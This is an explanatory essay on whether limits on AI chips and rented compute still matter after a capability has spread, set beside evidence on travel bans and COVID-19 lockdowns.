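# Restricting Access to Compute After an AI Capability Has Spread

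## What it means to restrict compute after a capability has spread

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. For the largest models it comes from specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. Because the chips are physical goods and few companies can make them, a government can limit who buys them or rents time on them. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Such limits are easiest to understand as prevention, when a government withholds chips before a rival or a reckless developer has built anything dangerous. They are harder to understand once several developers have the capability or a capable model is free to download. Their effect then depends on what still needs chips.

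### Training, inference and weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of software that applies them to an input. Training sets the weights. The model processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and the training software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 of these operations. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, which leaves the weights unchanged.

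Training a model takes far more compute than using it to answer one query, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains. But most AI compute goes to inference, which means running trained models, because popular services answer so many people. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that inference makes up 90% of its workload. A person can therefore run one copy of a model on fairly little hardware, while a company with millions of customers needs data centres. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task or changes its behaviour, typically takes much less compute than the original training.

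Who holds the weights also matters. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send requests, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

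Unlike chips, model weights can be copied at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models: large installations are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms control the supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

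### How a capability spreads, and what a limit can still reach

A capability spreads in roughly five stages, though it can skip some. For instance, someone who steals a closed model's weights needs neither the method nor a training run.

A capability begins to spread when others learn that it is possible. For example, when a company demonstrates a model that finds security flaws on its own, its competitors learn that such a model can be built. Export rules don't affect that knowledge, but the competitors still need chips to find a working method through experiments, train a model, and operate it. A limit on compute can therefore restrict the most activity at this stage.

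Next, someone publishes the method. Readers of the paper can skip much of the trial and error, which itself used compute, and algorithms spread too easily for a government to contain. But an imitator must still do the full training run, which needs a large and conspicuous cluster of chips, so a limit on compute can still keep them from completing it.

A capability can spread to several developers even if the leaders share nothing. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling, so groups with fewer resources reproduce a capability after a short "critical period". Restricting compute after that cannot take the capability away from developers who have it, but it can delay those who don't and reduce the number of customers the existing owners serve. It can also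 slow the development of further capabilities, which may matter more. In Heim and Pilz's illustration, the biggest spender has already reached a second, more dangerous capability by the time a smaller developer reaches the first.

The largest change comes when one of these developers releases the weights. Others can then use the capability without training a model themselves, so a cap on training no longer affects who has it. A model can become downloadable soon after it is built. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because it judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay was two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Governments also can't count on the safeguards inside a released model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted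 in its assessment of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

After a model is released, limits on compute can restrict inference by capping how many copies someone runs and how fast. They can also restrict fine-tuning, though less, since fine-tuning needs so little compute. Sastry and colleagues concede that controlling compute works less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available, but they still see a use for it in detecting who has the largest capacity for inference.

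Last, chips that can run the model become common. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the best models of a given date within a year or less (*Open-weight models*). A ban on new sales limits only growth and replacement, because installed chips keep running, and the American controls have made exceptions for consumer hardware such as gaming chips. A government can also regulate what owners do with chips they already have. The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing power does this for some foreign data centres, which may need a new authorisation if they change whom they serve, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Regulating a single copy of a model on a private machine would first require finding it, which Sastry and colleagues consider extremely difficult.

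### The kinds of limit

Governments can restrict compute at several points between the chip factory and the user. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the main instruments and identified the assumptions about enforcement behind each one. The right-hand column below mostly follows that analysis.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sales of advanced chips to a country or a buyer | Knowing where the chips go after the sale, including resale through third countries |
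| Controls on chipmaking tools | Sales of the machines that make advanced chips | The absence of another supplier with comparable machines |
| Remote-access controls | Rental of computing power in someone else's data centre | Data centres that know who their customers are and who owns them |
| Caps on training runs | The number of operations in one run | A trustworthy count, and no splitting of the run across reporting boundaries |
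| Customer checks | Large-scale rental by customers who conceal who they are | Coordination among providers, since a refused customer can go to the next one |

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without ever receiving the chips. A control on shipments alone can therefore miss remote access.

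Caps on training runs are still proposals. Legislators have so far preferred thresholds that trigger duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it doesn't stop them from training such models. Ansari found that regulators depend on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Chips that metered their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into wide enough use, and a capability can spread widely in that time.

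These limits also differ in breadth. A broad restriction applies to a whole class of chips or services, or to a whole country, while a targeted one applies to named users or uses. The American controls of 2022 were broad in the buyers they covered, Chinese organisations in general, and narrower in the products, mainly data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues list several drawbacks of broad denial. It worsens relations between states, gives the excluded country a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, blocks harmless and useful work, and concentrates power among those who keep their access. They favour research into more targeted restrictions. Late in the spread, however, these are hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of the people who have downloaded a model. A broad limit needs no such list, but many of the people it affects will be using compute for something else.

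### How quickly open models follow closed ones

The time between a closed model's release and the appearance of an open-weight model of similar ability is a rough measure of how fast capabilities now spread. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated this lag at four months on average. Its researchers compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

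The four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. The method is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the real frontier may be further ahead than public scores show.

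AISI estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in attacks on computer systems. On 70 narrow tasks that test particular skills, such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also tested models on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In one of these, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

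The Institute warns that its results cover only cyber capabilities and can't be used to infer the lag in other fields. It also declines to predict whether the lag will keep narrowing. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps it had seen, and the July comparison could not show whether open models would repeat them. Later results are mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test of offensive tasks in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the leading American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. That index and AISI's tasks are different tests, so the two estimates do not establish a trend. They are of the same order of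 magnitude, however, and a government that starts drafting a restriction when a closed model first shows a new skill should expect to have months before a model with a similar skill can be downloaded, unless the skill proves unusually hard to copy.

### Terms from epidemics, and the need for a counterfactual

Governments have far more experience of late restrictions in public health, where they have closed borders and ordered people to stay at home with a virus already in circulation. The effect of these measures depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. If R is 1.5, a hundred infections lead to 150 in the next round of transmission and to more than 5,700 in the tenth. If R is 0.8, the hundred shrink to about 11 over the same ten rounds. A stay-at-home order can lower R, while a border closure keeps out imported cases, people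 who caught the disease elsewhere. Early on, imported cases start the local chains of transmission, so closing the border can stop some chains from starting. Spread is established once most infections come from local transmission. If travellers then bring in 10 infections for every 1,000 that arise locally, a perfect border closure removes about 1% of new infections and leaves R among residents unchanged.

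The effect of a restriction, whether on travellers or chips, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe the second of these, the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, for example from similar places that imposed no restriction. Simply comparing before and after can mislead them badly. Infections that fall after a lockdown may have been falling already, because frightened people stayed at home before any order.

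The lag of open-weight models poses the same difficulty. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese developers, who have worked under American chip controls since 2022, so the four-month lag was measured with controls in place. Without them, the lag might have been shorter, or much the same if something other than chips was holding these companies back.

Building a capability and using it need very different amounts of compute, so a late restriction's effect on each is a separate question. The first is how much later a developer who lacks the capability will reach it if a government limits that developer's compute. The second is how much less people who already have the model can do with it, and for how long, if they cannot get more chips.

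## Travel bans and border closures once a disease has arrived

A travel ban reduces the number of infected people who leave a place where a disease is spreading. It does not slow the spread there, but it delays outbreaks elsewhere. This delay is easier to estimate than the delay from a limit on chips, because epidemics grow roughly exponentially at first. A short calculation gives a rough figure, which can be checked against simulations of the 2009 H1N1 influenza and COVID-19 pandemics.

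### How much time a partial ban buys

Early in an epidemic, infections grow by a constant percentage each day. After t days, the number of infected people at the source is proportional to e^(t/τ), where e is about 2.72 and τ (tau) is the time it takes for the number to grow by a factor of e. The number doubles about every 0.69τ.

Suppose that a fixed proportion of the infected people fly to a certain city each day. The number of infected arrivals then also grows as e^(t/τ). A government that cuts travel by a fraction α multiplies those arrivals by (1 − α). The source now sends as many infected people as before only once its epidemic is 1/(1 − α) times as large, and growing by that factor takes

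delay = τ × ln(1/(1 − α)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Cutting travel by half therefore delays arrivals by one doubling time, and cutting it by three quarters delays them by two. Going from a 90% cut to a 99% cut gains as much time as the first 90% did. The volume of traffic does not appear in the formula, so a busy route and a quiet one gain the same number of days.

| Cut in travel | Delay as a multiple of τ | H1N1 influenza, 2009 (τ about 5.5 days) | COVID-19, early 2020 (τ about 6.1 days) |
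|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.51 | 2.8 days | 3.1 days |
| 80% | 1.61 | 8.8 days | 9.8 days |
| 90% | 2.30 | 12.6 days | 14.0 days |
| 99% | 4.61 | 25 days | 28 days |

The formula holds only while infections at the source are growing exponentially and the city has no outbreak of its own. Once an outbreak starts there, later arrivals add to an epidemic that would continue without them.

### The influenza pandemic of 2009

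Air travel to and from Mexico, where the H1N1 influenza first spread, fell by about 40% in May 2009. Some governments had restricted travel or advised against it, and many passengers chose not to fly. *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1* (Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues, 2011) simulated the pandemic with and without this fall in traffic to estimate its effect. The model divides the world into 3,362 populations around transport hubs in 220 countries and links them with airline and commuting data. Within each population, people catch the virus, become infectious after a short interval and then recover, and each step is partly random. The researchers used a million simulated pandemics to find the parameters that best reproduced the dates of countries' first cases.

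In these simulations the fall in travel delayed the first case in other countries by less than 3 days on average. The formula gives nearly the same answer. Bajardi and colleagues put the reproduction number R at 1.75. People became infectious after 1.1 days on average and stayed so for 2.5 days. In a model of this type the daily growth rate r, which is 1/τ, satisfies

(1 + 1.1r)(1 + 2.5r) = 1.75.

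The solution is r = 0.183, so τ is about 5.5 days and a 40% cut gains about 2.8 days. This is an approximation, since the full model also varies R with the season.

For a 90% cut, the formula gives a delay of 12.6 days, and the simulations gave about two weeks. These figures are less comparable than they look, because Bajardi and colleagues measured the delay against a simulation that already included the observed fall in travel, whereas the formula's delay is relative to unrestricted travel. Health measures in Mexico also slowed the epidemic there for a time, which lengthens τ and therefore the delay. Still, the largest cut they tested gained less than 20 days for every country they examined. Starting earlier hardly helped, since the delay stayed under 20 days even when restrictions began six weeks before the international alert.

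A two-week delay gives a health service time to improve its surveillance and move supplies. It is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, as Bajardi and colleagues point out, so in 2009 the delay would have ended long before the main remedy was ready.

The group also examined whether travel cuts could have contained the virus in Mexico altogether. They used a simpler model and a second reproduction number, which counts how many further populations each affected population infects. This number must fall below 1 for containment. Direct flights from a few hub airports to a great many places keep it well above 1 unless the disease spreads very poorly or travel almost stops.

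### Wuhan, January 2020

China closed the city of Wuhan, where COVID-19 was first identified, on 23 January 2020. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied the closure in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*. They fitted the same global model to the cases that travellers had carried abroad and estimated that infections had been doubling every 4.2 days, which makes τ about 6.1 days.

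In the simulations, the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by about 3 days, or 3 to 5 according to the paper's summary. On the eve of the ban, by the central estimate, Wuhan had about 118,000 infections and the rest of mainland China already had some 7,500, enough to keep the epidemic going there.

Other countries benefited more, for a while. About 86% of the cases that reached them from mainland China had come from Wuhan, and the ban cut the total from mainland China by 77% in early February. Within two to three weeks the number was rising again, because Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and other cities that the ban did not cover had become the main sources.

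Chinazzi and colleagues then simulated restrictions on all travel to and from mainland China, alone and combined with measures that reduced transmission. The table shows how many imported cases other countries would have been detecting each day by 1 March.

| Transmission in China | 40% cut in travel | 90% cut in travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 170 | 35 |
| Reduced by a quarter | 26 | 5 |

A modest reduction in transmission combined with the weaker travel limit did better than the strict travel limit alone. This is because a travel cut reduces arrivals by a fixed proportion, while slower transmission lowers the growth rate, so its effect compounds. Without reduced transmission, even the 90% cut delayed the Chinese epidemic by no more than two weeks, in line with the 14 days the formula gives.

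Quilty, Diamond and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the geographical spread of COVID-19*, looked more closely at Beijing, Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. They combined mobile-phone location data with estimates of how common the infection was in Wuhan to simulate the outbreaks that infected travellers would have started. The closure cut average daily departures from Wuhan by 93%, and within two days each of the four cities was receiving fewer than one infected traveller a day.

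The travel restrictions still came too late for the four cities. Most people with COVID-19 infected nobody and a small minority infected many, so a single infected arrival usually didn't start a lasting outbreak. With the values that Quilty and colleagues used, one infected arrival has roughly a one in eight chance of starting one, and about 23 make an outbreak 95% likely. By 23 January Beijing had received about 465 infected arrivals, which had led to about 4,000 local infections (uncertainty range 1,400 to 25,000). In Hangzhou, the least affected of the four, the central estimate was about 1,000 local infections.

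The group then varied R within the cities after that date. With R unchanged at 2.2, infections continued to grow exponentially. With R at 1.1 they held roughly steady, and with R at 0.55 they declined towards zero. In each case, closing Wuhan made almost no difference to the curve. Cities of fewer than 7 million people may have benefited more, because infected travellers reached them later.

Both groups compared simulated epidemics with and without the closure of Wuhan, but real records exist only for the epidemic with the closure. Those records partly support the models. Chinazzi and colleagues' projections for each province correlated well with reported cases (0.74, where 1 is perfect). Quilty and colleagues' model produced considerably more local infections than health authorities found in Guangdong, the province around Shenzhen, perhaps because testing there focused on people who had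 travelled.

Targeted bans have also missed later sources of infection. *Evaluation of modelling study shows limits of COVID-19 importing risk simulations* (Miyachi, Tanimoto and Kami, 2020) collected early cases from 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 442 patients with a known travel history, one had been to China. Restrictions on travel from China may have helped keep that number low, but the other infections were coming from elsewhere. In late 2021, Britain restricted travellers from southern Africa in response to the Omicron variant. Many Omicron lineages had already arrived, and the United States, whose travellers faced no restriction, soon became an important source. Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, notes that travellers can also avoid a ban by going through a third country, and that they may hurry to arrive after a ban is announced but before it starts. Such a rush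 is hard to demonstrate for Wuhan. About 1.7 million people left in the three days before the closure, but Quilty and colleagues found a similar surge before the same holiday, Lunar New Year, in 2019.

### Why the share of imported cases matters

The effect of closing a border depends on what share of a country's new infections come from abroad. Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19*, modelled this for countries around the world. They divided the number of infected travellers each country would expect on an average day in May and September 2020, without travel restrictions, by the number of infections it would expect from spread inside the country.

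The effect of closing the border depends on R as well as on this ratio. When R among residents is below 1, every chain of infection dies out, but travellers keep starting new ones. Each imported case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections, including itself, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If infected travellers arrive at a steady rate and R is 0.9, only a tenth of the infected people are travellers, yet every infection traces back to a traveller, and closing the border would end the epidemic. If R were 1.5 and travellers made up the same tenth, the epidemic would keep growing after the border closed.

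Russell and colleagues also found that strict travel restrictions might have little effect, except in countries with few infections of their own and many arrivals from abroad, or in countries whose epidemics are close to the tipping point between shrinking and growing. A border measure can therefore matter even after local spread has begun, if domestic measures have already brought R down to about 1.

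### What the case records show

These findings about the effect of borders all come from models. The effect is harder to isolate in recorded cases, because governments rarely closed a border without taking other measures too.

Hong Kong, for example, began to require 14 days' quarantine of travellers from mainland China on 8 February 2020, four days after officials had confirmed three locally acquired cases. Most mainland visitors had permits for only 7 days, so the rule effectively shut them out. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of Hong Kong's border restriction policy*, Zhu and Tan (2022) estimated what would have happened without the rule by building a "synthetic" Hong Kong, an average of other Chinese cities weighted to resemble Hong Kong in the two weeks before the rule. By 6 March, Hong Kong's total had risen from 26 cases to 107, while the synthetic city's had risen from 25 to 30.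 When Zhu and Tan dropped every comparison city that had restricted travel between cities, the synthetic total was still only 36.

The mainland cities in the comparison traced contacts, controlled entry to housing compounds and checked temperatures at shop doors. Hong Kong did little of this at the time, and it still admitted travellers from other countries. The comparison therefore does not show that the restriction raised infections. Zhu and Tan's result is good evidence that closing one border was a poor substitute for domestic measures once the virus was spreading locally, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Hong Kong had left the border open and changed nothing else.

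*Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* (Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study of records. A quasi-experiment uses differences in when and whether governments acted in place of random assignment. The study covered 166 countries from January to early June 2020 and distinguished targeted closures, which barred non-essential travel from named countries, from total closures, which barred it from everywhere. It found that closures temporarily slowed transmission, and that total closures did so more than targeted ones. The global reproduction number (R) rose after the earlier wave of targeted closures, then fell by 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.05) after the wave of total closures, which the study dates to 19 March.

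Results for individual countries varied widely:

| Type of closure | R fell | R rose | No effect or mixed | Closures analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 12 | 10 | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 41 | 28 | 34 | 103 |

Countries that closed their borders after 21 March did worse, which fits the view that late closures achieve little. The size of the average effect is less reliable. Using one method, which compares countries with similar characteristics, the group estimated that a total closure lowered R by about 1.2 from a starting value near 2.4. Keeping travellers out could hardly have halved transmission among residents. Some of the fall may come from calculating R with total case counts, which don't separate infected travellers from people infected locally. More of it probably comes from other changes in March 2020, when governments closed workplaces and people avoided one another. Poirier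 and colleagues repeated the comparison with countries matched on such measures and still found an effect. But they regard a border closure partly as a signal that makes people take other precautions, and accept that nobody can fully separate the effects of the two. They advise against relying on the point estimates. They also cite two earlier quasi-experimental studies, one of 235 countries and territories and one of nine African countries, that found no significant effect.

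There is little other evidence. Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023), in *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, counted 135 studies across five systematic reviews, of which 92 were models and 43 were observational. Only 12 of the observational studies examined any kind of travel restriction, and none examined border closure alone. Most of the 43 covered periods that ended by April 2020, so they contain very little about closures that governments kept or introduced after the virus was widespread. In one of the five reviews, about half the observational studies had a high risk of bias because other measures were in force at the same time.

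Genetic sequencing measures the effect of border controls more directly, because it can show whether a virus came from abroad or was already circulating. One study that Grépin and colleagues describe found that Switzerland's strictest border measures cut the number of virus lineages arriving from abroad by 86 to 98%. Together with the Wuhan data, this is good evidence that strict controls keep out most infected travellers, but the evidence that keeping them out changes the course of an established epidemic is far weaker.

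### Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands

A few places kept the virus out, or nearly so, for much longer than two weeks. Tonga, Samoa and Kiribati closed their borders in March 2020, before any known local spread, and none had a community outbreak until 2022. New Zealand already had some local transmission when it shut out most foreigners that month. It ended that transmission with a strict stay-at-home order and afterwards quarantined arriving residents.

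Travel bans accounted for only part of the reduction in Australia's imported cases in early 2020. Liebig, Najeebullah and colleagues (2021), in *Should international borders re-open?*, modelled infected arrivals using border records and other countries' case counts, which they corrected for unreported infections. They estimated that Australia had about 6,000 imported cases between January and June 2020, 88% fewer than the nearly 49,000 it would have had with open borders. But the bans applied to foreigners, and part of the reduction came from Australian citizens and residents who stayed abroad or could not get a flight. In February, after the ban on foreigners arriving from China, only a fifth of the expected number of Australians returned from there. For arrivals from the United Kingdom, the largest source, Liebig and colleagues calculated that the ban on visitors alone would have prevented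 only 32% of imported cases. Even a ban from the first infected visitor onwards would have prevented just 35%, because most of the infected travellers were Australians coming home.

With τ at 6.1 days, the formula shows that an 88% cut gains less than two weeks. Adding a quarantine that catches nine out of ten of the remaining infections raises the effective cut to nearly 99%, but still gains only about four weeks. Australia and New Zealand held out for longer because the formula's assumptions no longer applied to them. Infections in the rest of the world stopped doubling every few days, so the number of infected arrivals stopped growing. When an infection got past quarantine, domestic measures could keep R below 1 and end the chain of transmission.

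The epidemiologist David Fisman criticises models that cover only whether a disease enters a country, because they leave out how differently countries control it afterwards. But he agrees that border controls cannot keep a disease out in the long term. Grépin and colleagues find that border measures played an important part in the places that eliminated the virus, but only together with strong domestic measures. They warn that the effects of the two are very hard to separate, because governments introduced many of the measures at about the same time. The island cases show that a closed border can keep infections low for a year or more, provided the country has not yet had an outbreak or has ended the one it had.

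## Stay-at-home orders and closures: what observational studies found

Stay-at-home orders, school closures and limits on gatherings lower R among residents, which border closures do not, so they can in principle shrink an established epidemic. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* that each infected person infected 3.3 others on average before governments acted. Measures would therefore have to cut transmission by at least 70% to bring R below 1 and shrink the epidemic.

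Transmission did fall that far in many countries in the spring of 2020. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall governments caused and which of their measures caused it. The word "lockdown" adds to the confusion because some researchers use it to mean only a legal order to stay at home, while others include the closures that accompanied it.

### Studies in which strict orders added little

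*Assessing mandatory stay-at-home and business closure effects on the spread of COVID-19* (Bendavid, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tried to isolate the effect of compulsory stay-at-home orders and business closures beyond that of milder measures. It compared eight countries that used such orders in early 2020 (England, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States) with two that did not, Sweden and South Korea. The researchers estimated how the daily growth in confirmed cases changed after each policy in each country's regions. To find the effect of the strict measures in France, for example, they added up the effects of all French policies and subtracted the total for Sweden, then repeated the calculation with South Korea.

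None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant benefit. In France, the strict measures appeared to raise daily growth by 7 percentage points relative to Sweden (95% confidence interval −5 to 19). Twelve of the 16 estimates showed faster growth under the strict measures, though only three of those differed significantly from zero.

However, the intervals are too wide to show that the orders had no effect. Before any measures, cases had been growing by about 32% a day on average. In all 16 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a cut of 30 percentage points in this rate, but a cut that large would have almost stopped the growth by itself. They could rule out a cut of 15 points in only 11 comparisons, and even that would have been a large benefit, lengthening the doubling time from about two days to about four.

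The choice of comparison countries is another problem. Reviewers for the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, who assessed the paper in March 2021, objected that South Korea's measures were hardly mild. The country traced contacts using video surveillance, phone locations and credit-card records. Bendavid and colleagues themselves estimated that South Korea's policies together cut daily growth by 33 points and England's by 10. Subtracting one from the other makes England's strict measures appear to have raised daily growth by about 23 points, when the difference may simply reflect how well South Korea traced contacts. The reviewers also noted that the method allowed no delay between a policy and its effect on case counts. In Brauner and colleagues' model, an infection takes about 11 days on average to be confirmed. The reviewers concluded that the paper provided little evidence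 that lockdowns had failed.

Bendavid later worked with Chirag Patel, a data scientist at Harvard, to test how much such results depend on a researcher's choices. *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (2024) used data on 16 types of government response in 181 countries during 2020 and 2021. They fitted nearly 100,000 statistical models with different combinations of policy, outcome and method. Outcomes improved after stricter measures in 42% of the models, and no type of measure was consistently helpful or harmful.

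Fitting a model many times does not remove an error that all the versions share. If governments tighten rules when an outbreak is getting worse, the rules will look harmful in most of these models. The models also estimate different things, such as cases after a school closure or excess deaths after a ban on events, so the 42% is not an estimate of any particular effect. The title of Patel and Bendavid's article for a general audience, *100,000 models show that not much was learned about stopping the Covid-19 pandemic*, fairly describes the result. National records of this kind cannot support strong claims that the measures worked or that they failed.

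*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, offers better evidence that legal orders added little. It measures shopping instead of infections, using mobile-phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting area but under different local rules, such as two hairdressers a few miles apart, only one of which had to close. Customers of both would have followed the same news and feared the same outbreak, so any difference in visits should mostly reflect the law. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Visits also began falling before the orders and fell more steeply in counties with more deaths.

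This comparison misses some of an order's effect. A closure in one county may alarm people in the next, and the method counts their reaction as voluntary. Shop visits are also a rough guide to infection risk, since an hour in a crowded bar is much riskier than ten minutes in a hardware shop. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders moved customers from restaurants and bars to grocers, which could lower transmission without much change in total visits.

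### Studies that found large effects

The best-known estimate of a large effect comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London, in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020). They inferred daily infections in 11 European countries from later deaths, then modelled how changes in R related to the dates on which governments introduced five kinds of measure. They attributed nearly all of the fall in R to lockdowns, which they estimated reduced R by 81%. They also estimated that the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020.

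Both results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Because R could change only when a government acted, the model attributed the effect of any gradual increase in public caution to official measures. Bendavid and colleagues point out that it attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last, which was a full lockdown in France but only a ban on public events in Sweden. The 3.1 million figure is also weak because it compares actual deaths with those in an epidemic where nobody becomes more careful as hospitals fill up, which is not how real populations behave.

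Brauner and colleagues used a similar model with much more data, covering 41 countries from January to the end of May 2020 and including confirmed cases as well as deaths. Because governments had introduced the measures in different orders and at different times, the researchers could estimate most of the effects separately. In the model, each measure multiplies R by a fixed factor, so the effects compound. The table applies their central estimates one after another, starting from an R of 3.3.

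| Measures in force | Further reduction in R | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.3 |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 1.91 |
| Schools and universities also closed | 38% | 1.19 |
| High-risk businesses, such as bars and gyms, also closed | 18% | 0.97 |
| Most other nonessential businesses also closed | 11% | 0.87 |
| Stay-at-home order also in force | 13% | 0.75 |

All the measures together lowered R by 77% (95% prediction interval 67 to 85%). On these central estimates, a country could have brought R just below 1 without a stay-at-home order. The order's own effect was small and uncertain, with an interval from −5 to 31%. Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 206 variations in the data and assumptions, and the central estimate of the order's effect stayed below 17.5% in 96% of them.

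A 13% reduction in R can still matter a lot when R is close to 1. If each round of infection takes five days, infections take about 80 days to fall to a tenth of their starting level at an R of 0.87, and about 41 days at 0.75. A stay-at-home order could therefore have halved the time that the other closures had to last. Early in an uncontrolled epidemic, the same reduction would have made almost no difference, because infections would have grown tenfold in about 11 days instead of 10.

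The study's main weakness is that the estimated effect of a measure may include the effect of behaviour changes that the researchers did not observe. Part of the 38% for schools and universities, for instance, may be due to parents who became more careful because they took the closures as a sign that the situation was serious. Brauner and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to such unobserved influences and found that the results were stable, but they accept that these tests are not conclusive.

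Researchers who compared American states and counties also found benefits. In *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2021) compared changes across counties whose orders began on different dates, and found that cases and deaths fell after the orders. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19 in USA* covers the period to mid-June 2020 and ranked stay-at-home orders second among five measures, after school closures, which is higher than Brauner and colleagues' figures would suggest.

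The Royal Society's 2023 review, *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, concluded that stay-at-home orders, distancing and limits on gatherings were repeatedly associated with substantial falls in transmission, and that stricter measures had larger effects. But nearly all the studies of distancing were observational, and none examined a place where only one such measure was in force. If many of them share a bias, their agreement is no more conclusive than Bendavid and Patel's 100,000 models. The review is good evidence that packages of strict measures reduced transmission, but much weaker evidence of how much each measure contributed.

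### Why the records are so hard to interpret

Governments imposed restrictions because cases were rising, which can make a useful measure look harmful. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* probably contains an example. Cases fell after bans on mass gatherings, school closures and the first business closures, but rose after stay-at-home measures. Bendavid and colleagues suggest that stay-at-home orders may have increased infections within crowded households. A simpler explanation is that governments issued the orders when earlier measures were failing.

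A measure can also look more effective than it is if a government imposes it just as people are becoming cautious anyway. The direction of the bias therefore depends on when governments tended to act, and researchers cannot correct for it just by adding more countries.

Governments also introduced several measures within days of one another. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks on average, but the interval varies between patients, so a sudden drop in infections appears as a gradual decline in deaths. If a government bans events on Monday and closes schools on Friday, researchers can hardly distinguish the two effects from death records. Brauner and colleagues' large dataset helped. For any two measures, it had on average 504 days of observations, across all countries, with one in force and not the other. They still could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing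 universities, because most countries closed both at almost the same time.

Countries almost always issued stay-at-home orders after all the other measures, or at the same time as the last of them. The 13% is therefore the effect of adding an order to closures of schools, offices and restaurants. An order that came first would have prevented many of the same contacts, and the closures that followed would then have appeared to add little. The figure is useful to a government deciding whether to add an order to existing closures, but it does not measure the effect of an order by itself, and more data of this kind would not make it possible to measure that.

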